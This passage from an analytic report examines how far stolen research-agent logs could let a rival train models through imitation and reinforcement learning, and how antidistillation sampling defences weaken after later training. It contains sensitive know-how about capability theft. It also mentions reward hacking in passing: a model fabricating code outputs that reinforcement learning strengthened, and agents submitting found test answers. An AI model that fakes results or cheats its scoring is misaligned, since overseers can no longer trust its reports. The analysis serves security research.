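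The rebuilt text can be useful without matching the original. When the helper had learned from R1 itself, some students did slightly better when trained on rebuilt traces than on R1's real ones. Real traces contain false starts, while the helper had already seen the answer and wrote a cleaner path to it. Cleaner traces are better for teaching a student to solve a known type of problem. In research, nobody has the answer in advance, so the false starts may be worth learning from.

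Kopiczko and colleagues found a similar effect with agents. They asked a model to explain each of the Qwen teacher's actions without seeing its reasoning. With these explanations, the smaller student scored 29.0% on AppWorld, compared with 17.9% for actions alone and 34.5% for summaries of the real reasoning. The invented explanations therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that the real summaries did. Further training may shrink the remaining difference. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that, after reinforcement learning, data anyone can easily get from current commercial models gave improvements equal to those from full hidden traces.

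### What research logs would lose

If stolen logs lacked the agent's private reasoning, the thief would probably lose least in the routine parts of research. When a training script crashes, the log shows both the error message and the repair, and a competent student can usually infer how one led to the other. The same is true of simple experiments, such as the AlphaLab agent's change from twelve layers to ten.

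Leaving out the private reasoning would lose more where an agent thinks for a long time and then does one thing. An agent may compare several experiments and run only the most promising, and its actions don't show the ones it rejected. It may also decide that a small gain is noise and move on, which in the actions looks the same as not noticing the gain. A model that explains the actions afterwards can give a sensible reason for the experiment that was run, but it can only guess what else the agent considered. These decisions are a large part of research judgment, so a student trained only on the actions could learn to run experiments well without learning to choose them.

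This is an inference from experiments on mathematics, science problems, programming, everyday applications and websites, where software could check the results of nearly all the tasks. None of the experiments compared full traces with bare actions on machine learning research. Cai and colleagues trained student models on research runs that included GPT-5's short discussions of its plans but not its full reasoning, and the students learned to finish many more experiments. No one has tested whether the full reasoning would also have taught them to design better ones.

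## Reinforcement learning and value models built on logged runs

Imitation trains a student model only towards what its teacher did. A capable rival would follow it with reinforcement learning, so that the student also learns from its own attempts. AI companies already combine the two. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used three cycles of imitation and reinforcement learning to develop its models. In Du and colleagues' study of research agents, reinforcement learning raised the medal rate by another ten points after the student had been trained on the teacher's runs. The value of stolen logs therefore depends partly on how well they prepare a student for reinforcement learning.

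### Why a rare success is enough

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the student sometimes does already. In a common version, the student makes, say, 64 attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If all 64 fail, none is better than average, so the student learns nothing from the problem. If one succeeds, training makes that attempt more likely and the other 63 slightly less likely.

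*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), which is its pass@64. A student that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts has a pass@64 of only 6%. The two would look almost equally bad on an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, but in groups of 64 attempts, the first gives reinforcement learning a success to reward about twelve times as often.

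Two students with the same accuracy can also differ in pass@k. Suppose the first succeeds 2% of the time on each of two problems, while the second succeeds 4% of the time on one and never on the other. Both average 2% accuracy, but average pass@64 is 73% for the first and 46% for the second. However long the second student trains on the problem it never solves, it will have no success there to learn from.

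### Imitation, practice and both together

Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems by imitation, by reinforcement learning, or by one followed by the other, using the same questions each time. The teacher they imitated was usually a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of problems: GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and the harder Minerva Math and MATH500.

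| Student | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

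The combination had the highest average for all five students. For the three Qwen students, its lead over reinforcement learning alone was only 0.5 to 1.3 points. That is too small to mean much, since another comparison in the same paper gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model 62.0% after reinforcement learning, rather than 64.6%. In later tests, Qwen2.5 students reached the same level whether or not they had imitated a teacher first. The main evidence for combining the methods is therefore the gain of six to seven points for the Gemma and Llama students.

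Javaheri and colleagues also tested imitation and reinforcement learning separately on three larger models. Reinforcement learning did better on two of them, as it had on all five smaller models, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.7% after imitation and 79.3% after reinforcement learning. This model often wrote Python code and then made up the code's output. Because it often reached the right answer that way, reinforcement learning strengthened the behavior. Imitation removed it because the teacher never solved problems with code. Reinforcement learning could similarly strengthen a research agent's tendency to invent results if it rewards only the final score, and training on a good teacher's logs might help correct this.

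### Covering the teacher's methods or settling on one

Pass@k results suggest why imitation helps the reinforcement learning that follows. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k up to 128. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy more than imitation did, but imitation did more to raise the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. After imitation, the student models could occasionally solve a wider range of problems, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable.

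The usual terms for this difference are *mode-covering* and *mode-seeking*. A mode is one of the ways a model tends to answer. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and with a diagram the other half. If the student gives the diagram a probability of 0.001, each diagram example adds about 6.9 to its loss, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. Imitation is mode-covering because this penalty pushes the student to keep both methods, even if the student makes mistakes with diagrams.

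Reinforcement learning imposes no such penalty. If algebra usually works, the student can stop drawing diagrams and lose very little reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore mode-seeking, meaning it can settle on one successful method and neglect the rest. The student then gets more answers right on the first try, but it may fail every time on a problem that requires a diagram.

Mathematically, the two methods measure the distance between student and teacher in opposite directions:

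imitation: D(T‖S) = Σₓ T(x) log [T(x) / S(x)]

reinforcement learning: D(S‖T\*) = Σₓ S(x) log [S(x) / T\*(x)]

Here x is a possible answer, and S(x) and T(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it. T\* is an imaginary perfect teacher that strongly favours correct answers. The imitation distance becomes very large if the teacher often gives an answer that the student almost never gives. The reinforcement learning distance weights each answer by how often the student gives it, so an answer the student never gives adds nothing to the distance. Javaheri and colleagues prove that minimising the reinforcement learning distance is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a small bonus for variety. They call the link between this result and pass@k speculative, but it fits their results.

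A student model trained on a strong agent's logs might propose the right kind of experiment in only one attempt in fifty, which would make it a poor researcher. But that may be often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it, if it can practise on problems where software scores the results.

### A defence that later training weakened

If practice can make up for a poor start, tests that stop after imitation may overrate measures meant to spoil a student's training data. Javaheri and colleagues examined one such measure, *antidistillation sampling*, which alters the teacher model's choice of words as it writes. It uses a stand-in student model to estimate which words would make a student trained on the text worse at a chosen task. Stronger settings harm the student more, but they also do more harm to the teacher's answers. At a high setting, one teacher model calculated the price of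 a 90-cent soda as 60 cents, then as 45 cents, and then abandoned the problem and began writing instructions for a mathematics teacher.

The student was the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The low, mild and high settings reduced its teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

| What the student imitated | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 40.3% |
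| Unaltered text | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High setting | 13.1% | 34.3% |

At the mild setting, the defence lowered the student's score by more than seven points immediately after imitation, but the loss disappeared after reinforcement learning. At the high setting, the loss persisted, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the student having had a very bad teacher.

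The test is less decisive than it looks, because imitating even the unaltered text raised the final average by only 0.3 points, so there was hardly any benefit for the defence to protect. The Minerva problems give somewhat better evidence. The student scored 36.9% on them without imitation and about 39% with it, whether the text was unaltered or altered at the low or mild level.

The defence worked better against the Llama student, which had more to gain from a teacher. After reinforcement learning, this student scored 27.9% if it had first imitated unaltered text, 22.3% if the text had been altered at the low setting, and 21.4% at the mild setting. Both altered-text scores are below the 24.3% it reached with no imitation at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered text may simply have been equivalent to text from a worse teacher, but that would still make it less useful to a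 rival. Even the low setting reduced the teacher's performance by a tenth, and weaker settings that reduced it less had no clear effect on the student.

### Reconstructed reasoning catches up

Javaheri and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning summaries, comparing Llama students trained on a teacher's full reasoning traces with students trained on traces that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. A student trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 40.7% on the easier problems and 16.1% on the harder ones. In the table, the score for harder problems is the average of the Minerva and MATH500 scores.

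| Stage | Easier problems, full traces | Easier, reconstructed | Harder problems, full traces | Harder, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 33.4% | 24.0% | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 36.7% | 21.5% | 21.8% |
| After a second round of both | 48.4% | 49.0% | 24.3% | 22.1% |

On the harder problems, the student with reconstructed traces caught up completely after one round. Javaheri and colleagues focus on these problems because a rival would mainly want help with what its own model can't solve. On the easier ones, the same student was still 12 points behind and did worse than a student that had never imitated anything. A second round closed that gap but opened one of about two points on the harder problems.

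The improvement came from the teacher's work. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on them gave no lasting benefit.

The result was similar with three commercial teachers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Javaheri and colleagues had full traces for the first two, and after reinforcement learning the students trained on reconstructed traces performed about as well as those trained on full ones. But the students did not benefit much from a better teacher. Averaged over all three problem sets, students trained on full traces scored 29.1% with Claude as the teacher, 28.8% with GPT-5 mini, and 30.5% with Qwen, a much older and smaller model with 14 billion parameters. Students that learned no more from Claude than from Qwen may also have been too weak to benefit from whatever the summaries left out.

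### Why OpenAI found a lasting advantage

These results appear to conflict with OpenAI's report that exact traces still beat summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's students trained directly on the summaries. Javaheri and colleagues also tried this, and their results agreed with OpenAI's. Their student improved at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no better than one that had never seen the summaries.

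The length of the reasoning probably matters too. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), hidden reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Claude's traces on these mathematics problems had a median length of only 175 tokens, so there was little for the final answers to leave out. When Javaheri and colleagues used longer traces from the same model, with a median of 430 tokens, the student did slightly better. Coding and security work can require much longer reasoning, and reconstructing it would involve more guessing.

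OpenAI's student models may also have had too little training to catch up. This explanation is weaker, because more training does not always make the better data less valuable. In the mathematics experiment, a small gap on the harder problems appeared only after the second round.

Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the student models they trained with reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters. They expect similar results for agents, whose intermediate actions and messages also reveal a good deal. A thief whose logs contained only summaries would probably lose less performance than imitation-only tests suggest, provided it could then train its model with reinforcement learning. For long research tasks, full traces would probably still be worth having.

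### Single steps as practice questions

Practising on whole research runs is slow, because each attempt can take hours. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to practise using logged runs. The software gives the agent the record of a run up to some point, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and scores the result. In the invented run from earlier, the record might stop just after the ten-layer network had beaten the twelve-layer one. The agent would propose the next edit, and a single five-minute training run would show whether it helped.

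The teacher was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It produced 10,000 runs on nine machine learning tasks, each limited to 15 steps and 30 minutes. To vary the runs, Liu and colleagues generated at least 100 ideas for each task, selected the ten that differed most from the others, and put one to three of them in each prompt. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate these runs, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 10,000 situations taken from them.

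The reward for each action was between 0 and 1. An invalid action or one that caused an error earned 0. An action that only inspected something, such as listing files, earned 0.5, and so did one that ran out of memory. If the agent edited the code and it ran, the reward was

R = σ(100 × improvement / (best human score − starting score))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the starting program has an accuracy of 0.60 and the best human result is 0.90. An edit that raises accuracy by 0.003, which is 1% of that gap, earns σ(1), or 0.73. An edit that closes 5% of the gap earns 0.99, and one that closes all of it earns 1.00.

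This reward makes very different tasks comparable, but it barely distinguishes a modest improvement from a breakthrough. An edit that lowers the score also receives less than the 0.5 given for listing files, even if the result shows exactly what to try next. The reward suits an agent that makes safe improvements one at a time, which is only part of research.

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on three of its training tasks and ten new ones. They averaged its improvement over each task's starting program across eight runs. The table lists each of the other models with the harness that gave it the best overall average.

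| Agent | Three training tasks | Ten new tasks | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without this training | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 34.6% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 35.8% | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| ML-Agent, 7 billion parameters | 18.0% | 15.9% | 16.4% |

ML-Agent did better overall than DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times its size, and came close to GPT-5 on the new tasks. Oddly, it was well behind both on the tasks it had trained on. Two of the ten new tasks, one on denoising and one on whales, account for nearly four fifths of its total improvement across the ten. Without them, the average improvement is 4.2% for ML-Agent, 2.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.6% for GPT-5. The agent learned something that carried over to new tasks, but less than its ten-task average suggests.

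Experiments that removed parts of the training showed that the agent needed both imitation and reinforcement learning to improve substantially on new tasks. Its average improvement was close to zero after imitation alone, −6.2% after reinforcement learning alone, and 15.9% after both. General reasoning ability did not replace the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning also failed when it began from a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, because that model never produced a valid action.

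Practising on more tasks also helped. The average improvement on new tasks was about 3% with three practice tasks, about 6% with six and about 16% with nine. When Liu and colleagues had the agent practise on whole runs for the same number of training updates, it reached only 2.9%.

The main comparison shows that logs from a weak agent can still supply useful practice questions. The teacher's next action doesn't have to be good, because the environment grades the student's own action. The comparison leaves out the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show whether the student overtook it.

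### Learning from runs that failed

Rivals can also use logs to train models that advise an agent rather than replace it. In *Seer*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. They used a shared collection of runs by several models to train a *simulator*, which predicts what a tool will return, and a *value estimator*, which rates how promising a run looks so far. They started both from Qwen models with 9 billion parameters.

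The simulator learned from 700,000 pairs of tool calls and responses. It takes only the call, such as a search query, as input and writes the expected result. Trainers normally mask these tool responses when they train a student to imitate an agent.

The estimator learned from about a million partial runs, each with the label

G = 0.95ⁿ × R

where n is the number of steps remaining in the run, and R is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A history ten steps before a correct answer has a label of 0.60, and one just before it has 0.95. Every point in a run that ended in a wrong answer has a label of 0.

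An agent using Seer proposes several next actions. The simulator predicts what each would return, the estimator scores the resulting histories, and the software carries out only the action with the best score. The agent then continues from the real response. The agent's parameters never change, so the same simulator and estimator can work with many different agents.

Failed runs are more useful here than in imitation, where Li and colleagues' student gained nothing from them. A search engine's response to a query is real whether or not the agent later gives a wrong answer, so the simulator can learn from it. The estimator needs failures because, from successful runs alone, it could learn to count the steps remaining but not to recognise a run that was going wrong.

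Research logs contain a lot of this material. Each discarded experiment in Karpathy's two-day run, for example, records a code change and its effect on the score. A model would need this data to predict whether a new change is worth trying.

Seer made a large difference to small agents. The table shows accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research. For comparison, it includes the result of running the agent four times and taking the most common answer.

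| Agent | Alone | Vote over four runs | Seer, 4 candidates per step | Seer, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 13.6% | 21.4% | 29.1% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 22.3% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 57.3% | 53.4% | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 68.9% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 72.8% |

One question was which contributor to a version of OpenCV, a software library, shares a name with a former Chinese head of government. Without Seer, the 9-billion-parameter agent found the right list of contributors but then ran loosely related searches and never answered. With Seer, it picked Li Peng from the list, checked the name with one more search and answered correctly after three tool calls.

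On much harder questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, the smallest agent improved only from 1.0% to 7.0%, and the largest from 34.5% to 42.5%.

Most of the smallest agent's improvement came from the estimator. Zhou and colleagues first had this agent carry out four actions at each step and evaluate the results itself, and it scored 16.5% on GAIA. Using the estimator to evaluate the results raised the score to 38.8%. Simulating the responses instead of carrying out every candidate action lowered it to 29.1%. Using the estimator in place of the agent's own judgment raised the 9-billion-parameter agent's score by less than one point and lowered the largest agent's by two. Zhou and colleagues also compared the estimator's choices for the largest agent with those of a GPT-5.5 model that was given the right answer. With four candidates on GAIA, the two choices matched 25% of the time, which is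 about what random choice would give. A rival whose agent was already strong would probably need a much better estimator than this one.

Predicting experiments could also be harder than predicting web pages. In response to a request to read a particular astronomy paper, the simulator correctly gave the NASA award number 80GSFC21M0002. It couldn't have worked that number out from the request, so it must have memorised it. A new experiment has no existing page to memorise, so the simulator would have to predict the result from some understanding of how training works.

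The study also does not show how much the failed runs contributed, because Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without them. The labels are crude because a sensible step in a run that later went wrong gets the same 0 as the mistake that ruined it. Many research runs have no correct answer, so a rival would have to choose another measure of success, such as whether the score improved within the next ten experiments.

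### What a rival needs besides the logs

A thief needs little more than the logs and some processors to imitate logged runs or train models like Seer's on them. Reinforcement learning also needs environments in which the student's actions have real consequences. To use a logged step as a practice question, as Liu and colleagues do, the thief must restore the code, data and software as they were at that moment. A log may record every command but leave out a private dataset or internal library that the commands used.

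The rival could instead build its own tasks, as Cai and colleagues did with GPT-5, though about two fifths of theirs did not work. Task difficulty also matters. Among the existing 32-billion-parameter models that Javaheri and colleagues compared, one trained by reinforcement learning on harder questions averaged 93.6%. Another, whose questions were probably too easy, averaged 85.1%, and a model trained by imitation averaged 91.4%.

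Simulators trained on logs might eventually replace some real environments. Zhou and colleagues cite several projects, including DreamGym and Qwen-AgentWorld, that use simulated responses to train agents. A student trained this way may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

Scoring programs have to be hard to cheat. If an agent can find the test answers and submit them, reinforcement learning will reward it for doing so, and it will cheat more often as training continues. Much of the research inside an AI company also has no automatic score, so stolen logs of that work don't give the student a scored task to practise on.

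Computing power is likely to be the largest cost. Javaheri and colleagues used four processors for each run and lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters, even though checking an answer to a mathematics problem takes almost no time. Checking a research idea takes longer because it requires running an experiment. Suppose a rival had 10,000 practice questions like those in Karpathy's program and made 64 attempts at each. At five minutes per attempt, the experiments alone would keep 1,000 graphics processors busy for a little over two days. If each experiment took a day, they would take almost two years.

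## What limits the transfer of research skill

A rival with complete logs could still train a student model that does research much worse than the teacher. The best-supported reasons are a weak student model, a poor harness, and errors that build up over long runs. A rich rival could reduce all three. Research decisions that were never logged would be harder to make up for, but there is little evidence on how much they matter.

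### Errors that build up

A student can copy its teacher almost perfectly at each step and still fail at long tasks. Suppose a run has 200 steps, and at each one the student has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the run. It succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the chance of a fatal mistake at each step is 0.1%, that rises to 82%.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, explained why one mistake by a model trained through imitation can lead to others. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will see the same kinds of examples in use as in training. But an agent's actions affect what it sees next. After a mistake, the student may face a situation that never arose in the teacher's runs, where it is more likely to make another. This mismatch between the situations seen in training and in use is called *covariate shift*.

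In the worst case, the student does nothing useful after its first departure from the teacher. If a run has T steps and the student departs at step t, it loses the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. With a probability of at most ε of first departing at any given step,

expected steps lost ≤ Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the number of steps the student could lose. With ε = 0.1%, it could lose about 20 steps of a 200-step run and about 80 steps of a 400-step run.

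Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the loss does not have to grow this way. Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error at each step as given. Foster and colleagues asked how small the error becomes when the student trains on whole runs with the usual logarithmic loss. A candidate student that would depart from the teacher anywhere in a logged run gives that run a low probability, so training counts against it. A longer run offers more chances to rule it out. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

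teacher's average score − student's average score ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of logged runs, R is the highest total score a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of *policies*, or complete rules for choosing actions, that the student could learn. The length of a run does not appear in the formula. With a million possible policies, 1,000 runs, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the student falls short by at most 0.14, whether each run has 20 steps or 2,000. A real language model could learn far more than a million policies, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

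Research agents meet some of the conditions for this result. An agent that gets one score for its best solution can't score higher just because its run was longer, and a language model uses the same parameters at every step. But most language models choose their words partly at random, which weakens the guarantee when they are the teacher. Halving the shortfall then takes about four times as many runs instead of twice as many.

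The student must be able to represent the teacher's policy, and this condition is the most likely to fail. A weaker student may keep making some error at each step no matter how many logs it trains on, and that error can again add up over the run. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that in the worst case there is "little hope" of an efficient training method that largely avoids this buildup.

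In experiments by Foster and colleagues, when students learned to control a walking figure or play an Atari game, longer runs did not increase their shortfall. But when students learned to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence, because a longer sequence needs a more complex policy. Research is probably more like the bracket task, since an agent on a long project has more past results to keep track of.

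The 13% figure is still too pessimistic for most research, because few mistakes are fatal. If a script crashes, the agent can read the error and fix it. If an experiment makes the score worse, Karpathy's program discards the change, so the mistake wastes only five minutes. A student that makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps but recovers from nine out of ten has a fatal error rate of 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 200 steps is again 82%. Logs that include the teacher's debugging give the student examples of such recoveries.

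The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats mistakes as independent. In a manual review of failed agent runs, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that earlier errors seemed to lead to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on text-based household tasks. It warns that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective.

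Experiments with coding agents suggest how much covariate shift hurts performance. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that students drifted further from the teacher's situations as a run went on. The researchers then let a student start each run and had the teacher take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without success, and the teacher then found and fixed it. Compared with ordinary imitation, training on the teacher's part of such runs gave a relative improvement of 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. These students solved 20.8% and 40.0% of a set of real software issues, respectively, so the absolute gains were only a few percentage points.

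In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had either the student or the teacher act at each turn, with the student acting more often as training progressed. The student trained on what the teacher would have done at every turn, including the turns when the student acted. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the same issues and one with 8 billion solved 29.8%, beating the best alternative training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points.

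A thief can't copy either method exactly, because a log does not show what the teacher would have done in the student's situation, but it could have another strong model make the corrections. Li, Qiang and colleagues used an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as their teacher. Reinforcement learning also trains the student on situations it reaches itself. Training on logs alone therefore does let errors build up, but in coding they fall far short of making the student useless, and there are several ways to reduce them.

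### A student that is too weak

For a time, the best-known evidence on copying a rival's model was discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

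The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, a student followed the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its answer was confidently wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. The raters, who were not experts, often missed such errors. Someone who judged a student by how much its research notes sounded like the teacher's could also miss them.

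More encouragingly for a rival, the same study found that a student trained on about 6,000 examples of answering Wikipedia-style factual questions came close to ChatGPT on that narrow task. Starting from a larger model also helped much more than adding conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation works for skills the data covers heavily, but that a weak model can't use it to catch up on everything.

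Later experiments fit this conclusion better than the paper's title. Students now start from much stronger models, learn from the teacher's intermediate work as well as its answers, and take tests that software can score. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap between Du and colleagues' student and a much stronger model. Research logs also concentrate on one kind of work, much like the narrow task in 2023. Coverage still matters, since Cao and colleagues' student improved more on familiar kinds of question than on others.

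A better teacher can produce a worse student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students from scratch on the predictions of teachers, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. As teachers improved, their students improved at first but eventually got worse, an effect called the *capacity gap*. A stronger teacher's predictions were harder for the student to match, until the student could no longer benefit from the improvement. Some students did better than their teachers.

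Busbridge and colleagues' experiments differ from training on logs in two ways. Their student models learned to match all the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while a log normally records only the word the teacher wrote. The students also learned to predict general text from scratch, whereas a rival would fine-tune a model that is already trained.

The evidence from agents is mixed on whether a capacity gap between teacher and student limits learning. In Raoof and colleagues' study, the strongest of five agents was the worst teacher, and a capacity gap is one possible reason. In Kopiczko and colleagues' study, however, small student models learned more from the stronger of two teachers. A capacity gap could hinder a rival with a small model, but there is little sign that it would stop a rival with a large model from learning from somewhat better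 agents.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data or computing power, distillation doesn't produce a better model than ordinary training. If something similar holds for research skill, stolen logs would save a capable rival time and money but would not let it reach a level it couldn't reach alone.

### Skill in the harness and search strategy

Some of an agent's apparent skill comes from its harness, which a student model does not acquire by training on the original model's reasoning and actions. Toledo and colleagues rebuilt AIDE, an agent that keeps improving its best solution so far, in a more reliable environment. The rebuilt AIDE won medals in 45.9% of competitions, compared with 35.2% in an earlier evaluation by other researchers using the same model, OpenAI's o1-preview.

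Changing the *operators*, the harness's instructions to the model for drafting, debugging or improving a solution, raised DeepSeek-R1's medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. More elaborate search strategies had made almost no difference with the old operators, but with the new ones the best strategy reached 47%.

Differences between whole systems can be larger. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared its research agent with those of other groups on 30 competitions. Five of the other agents each used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and a single graphics processor. After 24 hours, their average rankings ranged from the 39.5th to the 69.6th percentile of human competitors. The choice of model cannot explain this range.

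Transfer also depends on how a system measures progress. AIRA2 scores every solution on the same hidden data and uses separate data to choose the final one. When the agents scored their own work, their average percentile after 24 hours was 56.8, compared with 71.8 for the full system. After 72 hours it was still 56.3, compared with 76.0. Lucky data splits and bugs had produced false improvements, and the agents had built on them. A student trained on logs from a system with reliable scores would learn to act on those scores, and noisier scores in a rival's system might badly mislead it.

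It is less clear which search strategy a rival should use. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. The agents' average improvement, measured as a share of the possible range of scores, was between 0.132 and 0.193. *The AI Scientist v2*, which explores a tree of solutions in four stages, had the highest average, but Karpathy's simple program, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, reached 0.192.

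Karpathy's program and the tree search did well on different tasks. The program scored 0.575 on a privacy task, against 0.482 for the tree search, but only 0.003 against 0.113 on a task about learning to represent images. Zou and colleagues suggest that a simple approach like Karpathy's works when many small changes help, and that a broader search works better when few do. They built an agent that starts with the simple approach and explores several branches once progress stops. It scored 0.208, but they tested it on the same 18 tasks that they drew the idea from, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

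Other conclusions about strategy have already changed. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, found that agents did better when they explored a wider variety of solutions. In the later version, variety was essentially uncorrelated with the final result.

A thief could get around this limit fairly easily. Some of the best strategies, including Karpathy's small program, are public. A weaker harness can also close much of the gap if it has more time. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced agents that could run and debug code freely with fixed single-step instructions, performance was 5.5 percentile points lower after three hours but only 2.3 points lower after 72. Du and colleagues' final model also kept most of its advantage when they moved it to Claude Code. A rival without the victim's harness would lose some performance and spend time on engineering,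 but it would not have to start again.

### What the logged actions take for granted

An action in a log may make sense only inside the company where it happened. Suppose an agent calls an internal tool that starts 64 versions of an experiment, waits for the results and opens a report comparing them. Even if the rival builds an equivalent tool, it may not have enough compute to run 64 experiments. The original agent may also have used information that isn't in the log, for example if the company had trained it on internal code. The rival's model could then learn to refer to files and datasets that the rival doesn't have.

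The logs supply some of the missing context. Whenever an agent opens a file, the log records the contents, so a large collection could include much of the code that the agents used most. Large datasets are much less likely to appear in full. The harness experiments described earlier show that unfamiliar tools can lower a student's score. It is plausible that a student would also do worse without a company's private code and data, but this has not been tested.

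The evidence on computing power is better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent with different numbers of graphics processors. The table shows the agent's average percentile among human competitors.

| Processors | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Their formula for these results is

P = 100g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

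Here P is the percentile, t is the time in hours and N is the number of processors, each with its own agent. After 24 hours, the formula gives about the 57th percentile for one processor, the 64th for two and the 74th for eight. Each doubling helps less than the last, so a rival with half the victim's computing power might do only slightly worse, while one with a small fraction of it would do much worse.

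Adding processors improved the results as well as speeding up the work. After 144 processor-hours each, the eight-processor setup was 7.5 percentile points ahead of the single-processor setup. But the agents had to build on each other's results to achieve this gain. Eight agents working separately reached only the 65.2 percentile mark after 72 hours, about the same as one processor running the full system. The program that decides which results to pass on runs outside the individual agents' actions, so a thief with only the individual runs would have to work out how it operated.

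### Questions that never reach the logs

A company's logs cover only the problems that people chose to give to agents. If a researcher considers 100 ideas, rejects 80 and gives the other 20 to an agent, the logs contain those 20 runs. A student model trained on them gets no examples of deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI's agents were much better at some kinds of work than others, which gives its researchers another reason to delegate selectively.

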